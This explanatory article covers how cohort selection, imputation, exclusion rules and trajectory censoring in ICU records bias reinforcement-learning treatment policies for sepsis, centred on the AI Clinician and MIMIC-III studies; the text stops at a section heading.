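# How data preparation and the definition of patient state bias treatment policies learned from hospital records: the case of sepsis

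## Learning a treatment policy from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for a good rule for making a series of decisions, often when the result shows only at the end. Since 2016, researchers have applied it to the stored records of intensive-care patients, most often patients with sepsis, hoping to learn from thousands of past stays how much fluid and blood-pressure medication a patient should get at each point. The algorithm cannot use hospital records in their original form, so researchers first choose which stays to keep, how to divide them into time steps, and how to define the patient's condition and the treatment. These choices determine what the algorithm can learn, and some of the common ones bias the result in a consistent direction, away from what happened at the bedside.

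### Sepsis and the argument over doses

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In the Imperial College London doctoral thesis *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) puts the number of cases at up to 25 million a year and mortality at 15 to 50%, depending on the definition and the group of patients. In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, so the circulation holds too little blood for its size and the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors correct this mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels.

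Nobody knows the right amount of fluid or vasopressor for a given patient. Fluid does not stop blood vessels from leaking, so some of it ends up in the tissues, and studies from several countries link large volumes to kidney injury, heart and lung failure, and death. About half of all rapid fluid infusions fail to raise the heart's output, which is their purpose. For years the standard was an aggressive protocol called early goal-directed therapy. Then three large randomised trials (ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe) overturned it and, in Komorowski's account, left doctors with little to replace it. Some clinicians argue for less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and even the target blood pressure is uncertain. Later in the illness, doctors may have to remove fluid with diuretics, which *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI information affects sepsis decisions, counts among the main treatments.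 *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the same competing risks and adds that each dose changes the situation in which the next decision is made.

This disagreement makes sepsis attractive for reinforcement learning. Because doctors treat similar patients differently, the records contain something like comparisons between treatments. An algorithm can, in principle, compare thousands of strategies that doctors improvised, whereas a trial can test one or two.

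### From a chart to a table of probabilities

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which represents a patient's stay as a trajectory of equal time steps. At each step, the state, *s*, summarizes the patient's condition and is the only information the treatment rule may use. The action, *a*, is the treatment recorded for that step. A transition consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the next state, *s'*. Each transition has a numerical reward, which in sepsis work is usually zero until the final transition, when it is positive if the patient survives and lower if the patient dies. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

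The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is never quite true for a real patient. Komorowski acknowledges that the records show only part of the physiology, but uses the simpler model because one with hidden states would require too much computation.

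To find a good policy, one common approach first estimates how patients move between states. When states and actions come from a finite list, the estimate needs nothing beyond counting. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, write it out for sepsis. In the notation used here, where N stands for "number of times in the data":

P(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

If clinicians gave action *a* in state *s* 100 times, and the patient's next state was *s'* 10 of those times, the estimated probability of moving from *s* to *s'* after *a* is 0.10. The transition model is the full table of these probabilities. Counting also gives the behaviour policy, which describes how the clinicians in the data treated patients. The estimated probability that they chose *a* in *s* is the number of times they did so divided by the total number of times patients were in *s*.

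From there the work is pure calculation. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and acting as well as possible afterwards, is

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [R(s') + γV(s')]

where the sum runs over every possible next state, R(s') is the reward for arriving there, and V(s') is the value of the best action available there. One way to solve this is policy iteration. It starts from an arbitrary policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to its highest-value action, and repeats until nothing changes.

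Policy iteration computes the exact best policy for a given table of probabilities, but it uses no other information about patients, so errors in the table carry over into the policy. Suppose that 10 of the 100 transitions in the example above led to survival and 90 to further illness. If a cleaning rule discards windows that lack some laboratory value, and this removes 50 of the 90 and none of the 10, the estimated chance of immediate survival doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. The algorithm will then recommend the treatment more often because of the higher estimate, even though the treatment is no more effective.

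A preparation rule that changes the counts therefore changes the model, and the learned policy is optimal for the changed model. Collecting more records does not correct this error, because applying the same rule to ten times as many patients only makes the estimate of 0.20 more precise. A better learning algorithm does not correct it either, since it starts from the same altered counts. Methods that learn values directly from the transitions, without an explicit transition model, have the same problem because the rule has already altered those transitions.

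### The AI Clinician

The standard case is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) traces the approach to a 2016 model by Komorowski and colleagues that already sorted patients and doses into a finite number of categories. The thesis describes the 2018 version at length. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2021), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt that version from the published code and noted where the code and the article differ.

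The data come from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 61,532 admissions between 2001 and 2012. The pipeline selects adults who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, the international definition since 2016. In practice this means a suspected infection (a doctor prescribed antibiotics and took samples for culture) and at least 2 points on the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. The thesis includes 17,083 admissions. Ji and colleagues ran the released code on the same version of the database and got 20,090.

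The pipeline then divides each stay into four-hour windows, averaging the heart-rate readings in each window and adding up the amounts of urine. Komorowski presents four hours as a compromise between catching sudden changes and coping with blood tests done a few times a day, and thinks one or two hours would probably have worked as well. According to the article, a trajectory runs from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. The code uses 28 hours before to 52 hours after, which gives at most 20 steps.

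Each window contains about 47 variables (the article lists 48, the code uses 47), including age and weight, vital signs, laboratory values, ventilator settings and fluid balance. The pipeline groups windows into states using k-means clustering, which treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. It starts with 750 provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each window is then represented only by its cluster number, from 1 to 750. The median state has 226 visits in the training data. Two absorbing states, which end a trajectory, represent survival and death at 90 days.

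The actions cover two treatments only: the total fluid in a window and the highest vasopressor dose in it. Each has five levels, zero plus four quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave, and the combinations make 25 actions. There is no action for diuretics, antibiotics or ventilation. The levels in Komorowski's thesis are these:

| Level | Fluid in 4 hours (mL) | Share of windows | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Share of windows |
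|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 23% | none | 83% |
| 2 | up to 50 | 19% | up to 0.08 | 4% |
| 3 | 50–180 | 20% | 0.08–0.22 | 4% |
| 4 | 180–530 | 19% | 0.22–0.45 | 4% |
| 5 | over 530 | 19% | over 0.45 | 5% |

The reward at the final transition is +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. All earlier transitions have zero reward. Komorowski considered rewarding intermediate goals such as a normal blood pressure but decided against it because the right targets are unknown and because improving short-term measurements has sometimes worsened survival in trials. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 18 steps away keeps about 83% of its weight.

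One trajectory from the thesis shows how little information about a patient remains after this preparation. The patient starts in state 116 and receives a small amount of fluid. Four hours later they are still in state 116, with the same fluid level and now a moderate vasopressor dose. They move to state 709 and then 313, on somewhat more fluid and no vasopressor, then to state 191, where they get neither. The last row is death, with a reward of −100. It directly follows state 191 whether the patient died within hours or two months later. Every trajectory gets a final outcome row, even when the stay continued past the cut-off, and this rule turns out to introduce bias.

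Once the trajectories are in this form, the pipeline counts transitions in 80% of the data, drops state–action pairs that occur five times or fewer, and runs policy iteration. This produces one recommendation for each of the 750 states. The transition model can also simulate patients. In a roll-out, as Ji and colleagues describe it, a computer draws an action from the policy and the next state from the model's probabilities, then repeats this until it reaches survival, death or the twentieth step.

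### What later work took over

Zhao (2026) notes in a review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, that sepsis has become the field's recurring test problem. Most studies of it also reuse the same data preparation. Sun and Tang write in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that existing studies "have mostly followed an established problem setup" with four-hour steps. Raghu and colleagues had already combined four-hour windows, 47 variables and the 5-by-5 grid of doses with a neural network in place of the clusters.

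Papers were still reusing parts of the Komorowski setup in 2026. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the Komorowski pipeline on MIMIC-III, but with continuous doses. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses the same definition of actions for 19,611 MIMIC-III patients. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests a general-purpose method on simulated robots and then on a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort with 25 actions. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV database and a smaller cohort of 7,501 patients, but keeps the 25 actions and the trajectories from 24 hours before to 48 hours after diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* uses an action grid of the same shape for low blood pressure during surgery.

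Reusing the same data preparation is reasonable because extracting a sepsis cohort from MIMIC is slow, the code for one version is public, and a new algorithm is easier to compare with an old one on the same data. But a flaw in the shared preparation then affects dozens of papers that look independent. If five algorithms trained on the same altered counts all rate a treatment as good, that is much weaker evidence than five separate findings.

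ICU-Sepsis goes furthest in sharing, providing a finished transition model with 716 states and 25 actions as downloadable tables. Choudhary and colleagues built it so that algorithm designers could test their algorithms on a sepsis problem without applying for access to patient data. They kept close to the AI Clinician's design but set the discount factor to 1 and the reward to 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive. They warn against drawing medical conclusions from the model.

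The benchmark also shows how much one preparation rule can change the results. Some treatments are so rare in some states that their transition probabilities are estimated from only a few patients. Choudhary and colleagues allow an action in a state only if it occurs there more than 20 times; the AI Clinician's threshold was 5. They built the model with each threshold, keeping everything else identical. The best possible policy saves 88% of simulated patients with the threshold at 20 and 96% with it at 5, a difference of eight percentage points in apparent survival. Actual survival in the data was 77%. With the threshold at 5, simulated stays also last 24.8 steps on average, compared with 13.3 in the records. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the algorithm favors rare actions that happened to precede good outcomes by chance. In support, they found that results varied more with the lower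 threshold when they removed allowed actions at random.

The same tables also contain a smaller discrepancy. When simulated patients follow the policy estimated from clinicians' decisions, their stays average 9.2 steps, about four fewer than the real stays used to build the model. Their survival rate is 78%, close to the real rate, so checking survival alone would not have revealed the error in length of stay.

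### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

A policy learned from records has not been tried on patients, so off-policy evaluation estimates how it would perform using data produced by another policy, in this case the clinicians'. The simplest approach is to compute the policy's value inside the transition model, but any errors in the model then carry over to the estimate. The main alternative is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trajectories in which the treatments resemble those the new policy would have chosen.

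For trajectory *i*, the weight is a product over its time steps, with π for the learned policy and β for the behaviour policy:

wᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

If the learned policy favours an action more than clinicians did, the ratio at that step is above 1; if it would rarely choose that action, the ratio is close to 0. Plain importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's return by its weight and averages over all trajectories. With enough data this gives the right answer on average, provided that the behaviour probabilities are right and that clinicians sometimes took every action the new policy might take. In practice it swings wildly. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried unweighted estimators on MIMIC-III sepsis data and got a spread many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range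 of −100 to +100. Most studies therefore prefer weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights:

V = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here Gᵢ is the return of trajectory *i*. The division keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but introduces some bias.

A weighted average is only as good as the number of trajectories that carry real weight. A policy that always picks a single action per state gives weight zero to every patient whose doctors departed from it even once. Komorowski softened the learned policy to avoid this, so that it takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. Yet if that 1% spreads evenly over the 24 other actions, one disagreement still makes a trajectory's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have, for the same behaviour probability. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample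 size:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is 1,000 when 1,000 trajectories have equal weight, but close to 1 when one trajectory holds nearly all the weight, however many patients the study includes. Zhao asks that healthcare studies routinely report it, alongside several estimators and simple clinical baselines.

Many recent papers instead use fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a function to predict the return from each state and action under the new policy. The function is fitted repeatedly to the immediate reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. For example, *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) reports a score of 0.679 for its policy and 0.528 for clinicians on MIMIC-III. All of these estimators take their states, actions and outcomes from the prepared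 data, so they can fail to detect errors introduced by that preparation.

The AI Clinician became famous for scores of this kind, which are now mainly of historical interest. On the fifth of MIMIC-III held out from training, weighted importance sampling gave the learned policy a median value of 87.7 for 90-day survival, compared with 51.9 for the clinicians' policy. The same fifth was also used to choose the best of 500 candidate models. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In two other datasets, one American with 79,073 admissions and one British with 3,539, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. The British comparison covered only vasopressors because those records had no fluid data. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 review, calls the AI Clinician an influential methodological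 example, which seems about right. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues had used similar data and a neural network to estimate a smaller gain, a reduction of up to 3.6 percentage points from a hospital mortality of 13.7%.

Gottesman and colleagues give a rule of thumb for relating a policy's value to mortality. The value is roughly 100 × γᵀ × (1 − 2m), where T is the average number of steps and m is the mortality. With γ at 0.99, stays of 13 steps and the thesis's 90-day mortality of 18.9%, the formula gives about 55 for the clinicians, close to the reported figure. For the learned policy to reach a value of 87.7 with stays of that length, mortality would have to be zero. Even if every stay ended after a single step, mortality could be no higher than about 6%.

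## Which patients and measurements remain after cleaning

The 18.9% mortality in that last calculation depends partly on data preparation, because it describes only the admissions that passed the cleaning rules in Komorowski's thesis. Other teams using the same database and definition of sepsis have kept from about 15,000 to 21,000 stays, with mortality between 9% and 21%. Each cleaning rule removes some transitions from the counts or adds some that never happened.

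### Who counts as a sepsis patient

The Sepsis-3 criteria require a time of onset and a baseline for organ function, but the records contain neither directly. Raghu and colleagues infer the onset from the times of a culture sample and an antibiotic. If doctors took the sample first, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours; if they gave the antibiotic first, the sample must follow within 24 hours. The earlier event marks the onset. For organ function, they assume that every patient had a SOFA score of zero before falling ill, so anyone who scores 2 or more qualifies.

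This includes people who may not have sepsis. A patient with long-standing kidney failure can score 2 points even when no sicker than usual, and surgeons often give antibiotics as a precaution. One of the stays that Ji and colleagues inspected was that of a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. The extracts they print from her notes describe a smooth recovery and discharge home on the fifth day, and don't mention infection. Her transitions are still used to estimate the effects of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. *A Knowledge Distillation Approach for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2023) avoids such cases by excluding patients admitted after cardiac, vascular or trauma surgery.

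The criteria also miss septic patients whose doctors took no cultures. The recorded time of onset depends on when doctors act, so if they recognize sepsis late, the whole trajectory shifts later into the illness.

Some patients enter a cohort more than once, so its size depends on whether one counts admissions or patients. The cohort in *Identifying and Analyzing Sepsis States* (2020) has 20,944 admissions but 16,546 patients, about a fifth fewer.

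### Exclusions for missing data and short stays

Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, lists the AI Clinician's exclusions: patients under 18, those with no record of whether they died, those with no documented fluid or vasopressor intake, and those whose doctors withdrew treatment. The mortality rule is hard to avoid because a trajectory without an outcome has no final reward.

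Raghu and colleagues exclude patients who received no intravenous fluid, whereas the AI Clinician study excludes those whose fluid data are missing. The two groups can look identical in a database, because neither has any fluid entries. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) reports that 17,812 of 19,611 patients received fluids, so excluding the other 1,799 would remove 9% of the cohort. Some of them were presumably mild cases who needed no fluid and recovered, and removing their transitions makes giving no fluid look more dangerous than it was. Others may have received fluid that nobody recorded, and it is right to exclude them.

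Several studies also limit how much data may be missing. Raghu and colleagues drop patients who lack 8 or more of the 47 variables. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) and *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) drop patients missing more than 25% of the values in their hourly trajectories, and the latter also requires a recorded weight. Taufiq requires complete vital signs for each of the first four hours in intensive care, which leaves 11,677 trajectories. Since staff measure sicker patients more often, these limits probably remove many mild cases. They can also remove patients who died before staff had drawn much blood, so the net effect could be to raise or lower estimated survival.

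A minimum length of stay has a more predictable effect. *Medical Dead-ends* requires at least 12 hours, or three four-hour windows. This excludes a patient who arrives in deep shock and dies after six hours, as well as one who recovers just as fast. Every remaining patient survived the first 12 hours, a period epidemiologists call immortal time. The estimated risk of dying in that period is therefore zero under every treatment, including those given to the excluded patients who died.

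### The same database, many cohorts

Two other studies keep more stays. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) applies the AI Clinician's conditions with hourly steps and keeps 20,587 admissions. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) keeps all 21,189 adult stays that met the criteria at least once. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and Singh) later reported 2,315 deaths among the 17,898 patients that Raghu's team selected in 2017. All the cohorts below come from MIMIC-III.

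| Study | Size | Rules besides adult age and Sepsis-3 | Deaths counted | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 15,415 stays | first 72 hours in intensive care | in hospital | 13.2% |
| Komorowski (thesis) | 17,083 admissions | AI Clinician exclusions | within 90 days | 18.9% |
| Raghu and colleagues | 17,898 patients | some fluid given; fewer than 8 variables missing | in hospital | 12.9% |
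| *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* | 18,472 patients | at most 25% missing; no hospital deaths after intensive care | in intensive care | 9.9% |
| Gottesman and colleagues | 19,275 patients | cohort adapted from Raghu and colleagues | within 90 days | 21% |
| *Medical Dead-ends* | 19,611 patients | at least 12 hours | within 48 hours of last observation | just above 9% |
| Ji and colleagues | 20,090 stays | AI Clinician exclusions, from the released code | within 90 days | – |
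| *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis* | 20,587 admissions | AI Clinician exclusions, hourly steps | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues | 21,189 stays | sepsis at any point in the stay | before discharge | – |

Mortality varies mostly with which deaths are counted. It is 9 to 10% when only deaths in or near the recorded stay count, about 13% for deaths in hospital, and 19 to 21% for deaths within 90 days. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) gives the last two measures for a single cohort from the newer MIMIC-IV database, in which 14.5% died in hospital and 25.1% within 90 days. By Gottesman and colleagues' rule of thumb, with 13 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the clinicians' value is about 72 at 9% mortality and about 51 at 21%, but a difference of that size does not measure how well they treated patients.

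*Reinforcement Learning For Survival* also excludes patients who left intensive care alive and then died in hospital. In the remaining data, no discharge from intensive care is followed by a hospital death, however early the discharge.

The cohort sizes are harder to explain. *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) follows the AI Clinician's procedure and reports exactly the same count as the thesis. That count is about 3,000 lower than the one Ji and colleagues got from the released code. The known differences between the article and the code seem too small to explain this gap.

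Huang and colleagues built MIMIC-Sepsis because earlier pipelines were inconsistent and poorly documented. They publish their code along with 35,239 stays, each divided into four-hour windows from 24 hours before the suspected infection to 72 hours after it. The benchmark covers ventilation and antibiotics as well as fluids and vasopressors. Its tasks are to predict outcomes such as death in hospital or the need for vasopressors, and it trains no treatment policy. Adding treatment data raised one neural network's AUROC for predicting vasopressor need from 0.779 to 0.911, but made almost no difference to the best model for predicting death in hospital. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

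The public MIMIC-Sepsis pipeline makes a debatable choice by accepting either an antibiotic or a positive culture as a sign of infection, whereas the AI Clinician requires both an antibiotic and a culture sample. Only 66.3% of MIMIC-Sepsis patients received antibiotics. The summary table also reports that 16.9% of patients received vasopressors and that 23.3% received vasopressors, ventilation and antibiotics together, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. Because the code is published, readers can look for the error.

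### The comfort-care exclusion

When doctors and family agree that further treatment will not help, doctors often stop the vasopressors and concentrate on comfort. The patient usually dies soon afterwards. An algorithm that learns from such a stay sees a stopped drug followed by death, and it has no way of knowing that the doctors had already given up on survival. The AI Clinician's pipeline therefore tries to remove these patients. According to Ji and colleagues, it excludes anyone who meets three conditions:

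- the patient died within 24 hours of the end of data collection
- the patient had received vasopressors at some point
- the vasopressors had stopped by the end of data collection

The first condition is a problem because it selects patients by their outcome. If two patients come off vasopressors at the same point and one dies the next morning, the rule removes the one who died and keeps the other, regardless of what the doctors intended.

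Suppose that, in some state near the end of data collection, doctors stop vasopressors for 200 patients and continue them for 100. Of the 200, 140 survive and 60 die within a day. Of those 60, 45 were in comfort care, and the other 15 died because the doctors stopped the drug too early. Of the 100 who stayed on vasopressors, 5 die. (These numbers are invented.)

| Patients counted | Deaths after stopping | Deaths after continuing |
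|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 200 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Everyone except true comfort care | 15 of 155 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| After the AI Clinician's rule | 0 of 140 (0%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

The middle row gives the comparison a doctor would want, in which the death rate is twice as high after stopping vasopressors as after continuing them. With no exclusion, it looks six times as high. With the rule, stopping looks perfectly safe and therefore the better choice. The rule keeps the deaths after continuing because those patients were still on vasopressors and so do not meet its third condition.

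The rule also deletes the whole stay, including everything before the drug was stopped. If a patient received high vasopressor doses for two days without improving, and the doctors then turned to comfort care, deleting the stay removes a case where high-dose treatment failed and makes high doses look better. The rule can therefore favour stopping vasopressors at the end of the record and high doses earlier on.

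No one appears to have measured the size of either effect in MIMIC-III. A simple first test would be to count the stays that the rule removes, then retrain the policy without the rule. Later descriptions make the issue easy to overlook because they read as though the database recorded the decision to withdraw treatment. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis* excludes admissions "in which treatment was withdrawn", and Taufiq's summary of the AI Clinician uses similar words. Huang and colleagues are more open about the guess, but their rule also depends on the outcome, since they drop patients who died shortly after admission on the grounds that this might indicate withdrawal of care.

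If all patients are kept, a policy can learn to copy the withdrawal of treatment. It would be better to exclude patients whose records show the decision to withdraw it, in an order to limit care or a note of a conversation with the family, whether or not they died.

### Filling the gaps in a chart

After selecting the patients, the pipeline cleans their measurements, first removing values that no living person could have, such as a temperature with a misplaced decimal point. A few such values could otherwise move a cluster centre far from real patients. But a strict threshold also removes real extremes. If a dying patient's systolic pressure falls to 45 and the rule deletes everything below 50, the next step may fill the gap with the previous reading of 85. The model then counts a transition from moderately low blood pressure straight to death.

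Carrying the last value forward is the most common way to fill a gap. If a patient's lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, is 4.0 at 6:00 and 1.8 at 18:00, with no test in between, the prepared data show 4.0 in three consecutive windows and then a sudden drop. Fluid given at 7:00 seems to have done nothing, and whatever the patient received just before 18:00 seems to have caused the drop. Liu and colleagues carry values forward and use the population average if a patient has no earlier value. Huang and colleagues limit how long each variable can be carried forward, with longer limits for stable ones such as weight.

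Nearest-neighbour imputation fills a gap with values from the windows that are most similar on the other variables. *Identifying and Analyzing Sepsis States* uses it, and so does MIMIC-Sepsis for variables with a moderate share of missing values. If the patient's heart rate changes, the set of similar windows changes too, so the imputed lactate can change without a new measurement. Carrying values forward has the opposite problem, because it makes a variable look stable when it may have changed. Either error can put a patient in the wrong state.

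For variables with less than 5% of values missing, Huang and colleagues fill each gap by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after it, so the filled values depend on a later reading. If blood pressure is 60 before a missing window and 80 after it, the filled value is 70, and part of the rise from 60 to 70 may be the effect of a vasopressor given during that window. The state then contains information that the doctor did not have when choosing the dose.

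Sometimes a stretch of time is missing. Ji and colleagues found a 20-hour gap between two consecutive steps in the bypass patient's trajectory, while all the other steps were 4 hours apart. Simple counting attributes those 20 hours of recovery to one four-hour treatment.

### Doses that nobody recorded

Unlike a missing blood pressure reading, a missing dose usually leaves no visible gap in the data. The pipeline adds up the fluid entries in each window, so a window with no entries gets a total of zero, the same code as a decision to give no fluid. Liu and colleagues warn that missing treatment data will make clinicians appear to have given less treatment than they did. Excluding patients with no treatment records does not correct single missing entries in otherwise complete charts.

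Even rare gaps in recording can matter where doctors almost always treat. Suppose doctors give vasopressors in 990 of 1,000 windows in a severe state and staff fail to record 2% of those doses. The data will show about 30 windows without vasopressors, but in about 20 of them the patient was receiving the drug. The estimated result of withholding vasopressors will then be based mostly on patients who received them. Thirty cases are well above the AI Clinician's cut-off for rare actions, so that filter would not remove them.

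In Taufiq's hourly version, the most common action is to give neither fluid nor vasopressor, which accounts for 16,659 of 46,708 windows (36%). The records cannot show how many of these were decisions to withhold treatment and how many were doses that went unrecorded. Liu and colleagues put zero fluid in the same category as anything up to 100 mL, so a window with an unrecorded slow drip can still be categorized correctly, but one with an unrecorded litre cannot.

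A patient may have had several litres of fluid in the emergency department or at another hospital before reaching intensive care, which is an obvious weak point in the data. *A Knowledge Distillation Approach for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* requires documented fluids from before admission. This requirement, the surgical exclusions and the other criteria leave 7,663 patients from MIMIC-IV, about a fifth the size of MIMIC-Sepsis.

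### What an ordered test reveals

Nurses record vital signs routinely, but somebody has to order a lactate test, usually because they are worried about the patient. Whether a value exists therefore depends on the patient's condition, including aspects of it that the record does not contain. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. In MIMIC-IV, Liang and colleagues found that patients who were monitored more intensively died more often.

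Filling in missing measurements can bias a treatment policy because the worry that leads a doctor to order a test also leads to more treatment. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient looks bad, orders a lactate test and starts a vasopressor. Another patient's doctor sees no reason to test, and the pipeline fills in a lactate of 2.0. The two patients can end up in the same state because imputation has removed the record of who was tested, which reflected the doctors' judgement. The first patient has the higher dose and the higher risk of death, so the drug looks harmful.

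The simplest remedy is to keep a record of which values were missing. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rescales every variable to an average of zero, then fills missing values with that average. It also adds a yes-or-no marker for each variable to show whether it was measured.

Liang and colleagues' 2026 method is more elaborate. It lets old measurements fade:

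filled value = d × last value + (1 − d) × average

Here d starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as time passes, at a rate learned separately for each variable. The model also receives the time since each measurement, the number of measurements so far and their recent frequency, plus similar information about clinical notes. The test was to predict which MIMIC-III patients still alive after 72 hours would later die in hospital. Filling gaps with averages gave an AUROC of 0.833, little different from the 0.838 obtained by carrying values forward. The new method reached 0.857 without notes and 0.886 with them.

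The effect on treatment policies was larger. In fitted Q-evaluation, with +1 for survival and −1 for death, a standard learning method without the missingness information scored 0.507, compared with 0.528 for clinicians. Adding that information raised the score to 0.679, so whether the learned policy appears to beat doctors depends on how researchers handle missing data. Without notes, the score was 0.574, so much of the gain depends on them. In the sickest group, with SOFA scores above 10, the policy scored 0.344 and clinicians 0.192. The policy also scored higher than clinicians in MIMIC-IV (0.634 against 0.521) and in eICU, a US multi-hospital database (0.604 against 0.534).

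These are still estimates from past records, and Liang and colleagues caution that bedside impressions and conversations can influence treatment without being recorded in the chart. The signal also depends on local testing habits. In a hospital that tests every patient's lactate every six hours, a lactate test is not a sign that the doctor was worried.

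## Cutting long stays short and the drift towards discharge

Researchers also have to decide where each patient's record stops. Some patients spend weeks in intensive care, but the AI Clinician deals with the first days of sepsis, so its code keeps at most 20 four-hour windows per stay. Many patients are still in intensive care when the twentieth window closes. The model's only reward depends on whether the patient is alive at 90 days, and an unfinished trajectory never reaches it. The code therefore adds a transition to every unfinished stay, from the last recorded state to 90-day survival or 90-day death, whichever occurred.

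Ji and colleagues call this rule censoring with terminal rewards. (In statistics, censoring means that a record stops before the process it tracks has ended.) The added transition records the correct outcome but places it too early. One patient whose notes they read had pneumonia and a large lung tumour. Twelve days after his trajectory ended, he, his family and his doctors agreed to limit treatment to comfort, and he died soon afterwards. The prepared data place his death directly after his last window and omit those 12 days, or 72 windows.

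The rule gives the correct survival rate for the clinicians' patients, because the outcomes are real and, on average, show how patients in a given condition at the cut-off fared under their doctors' continued care. The problem arises when the transition model counts the added row as something that can happen to a patient within four hours.

### How false endings spread to earlier steps

The transition model uses the same probability of moving from one state to another at step 2 as at step 20, so an ending that occurs only at step 20 raises the estimated chance of an ending at every step.

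An invented example with a single state shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 2% chance of leaving intensive care at every step, and the record stops after 20 steps. About 332 leave within that time, and the rule gives the other 668 a false ending. The patients contribute about 16,600 steps in total, and all 1,000 have an ending. The estimated chance of an ending is therefore 1,000 in 16,600, or about 6% per step, three times the true figure.

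| | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending at each step | 2% | 6% |
| Ended within 5 steps | 10% | 27% |
| Ended within 10 steps | 18% | 46% |
| Not ended after 20 steps | 67% | 29% |

In general, with a true chance p and a cut after T steps, the estimate is

p̂ = p / [1 − (1 − p)ᵀ]

The estimated chance of leaving at each step equals the true chance divided by the share of patients who really leave before the cut. If only a third of the endings are real, the estimate is three times too high. An earlier cut increases the error, so the estimate would be 11% per step with a cut at 10 steps, compared with 3.6% at 40.

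The AI Clinician has 750 states instead of one, which limits the harm from false endings. Komorowski computed the average step number of the windows in each state and found that some states contain only early windows and others only late ones. This is probably because some of the clustering variables build up over a stay. In a test on another database, the patient's total output was the variable that most affected which cluster a window fell into. If everyone at step 20 were in a state that nobody visits earlier, the false endings would affect only the end of the record. But many states mix early and late windows, and there the false endings also affect any patient who is earlier in their stay but resembles somebody at the cut-off.

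Ji and colleagues describe how this affects estimates for the sickest patients. Suppose a state of severe shock covers 1,000 windows, none of which came just before a real discharge. Sixty of them are twentieth windows, and of those 60 patients, 40 survive to day 90 and 20 die. Counting transitions then gives every patient in that state a 4% chance of moving directly to 90-day survival within four hours, including a patient who arrived in shock an hour ago.

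The false endings also distort comparisons between treatments. If doctors gave dose A in 500 of those windows and dose B in the other 500, and 10 of the dose A windows and 50 of the dose B windows were at the cut-off, dose B seems to end stays five times as often. The only real difference is that doctors tended to use dose B later. If most of the patients at the cut-off survived, dose B will also look like the better treatment.

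Komorowski acknowledges part of this in the thesis. If a patient is severely ill when data collection stops but survives, the last recorded treatment receives the full reward, although it had little to do with the outcome. A harmless treatment can likewise receive the full penalty if the patient looks well at the cut-off but dies weeks later.

### Why the discount factor makes it worse

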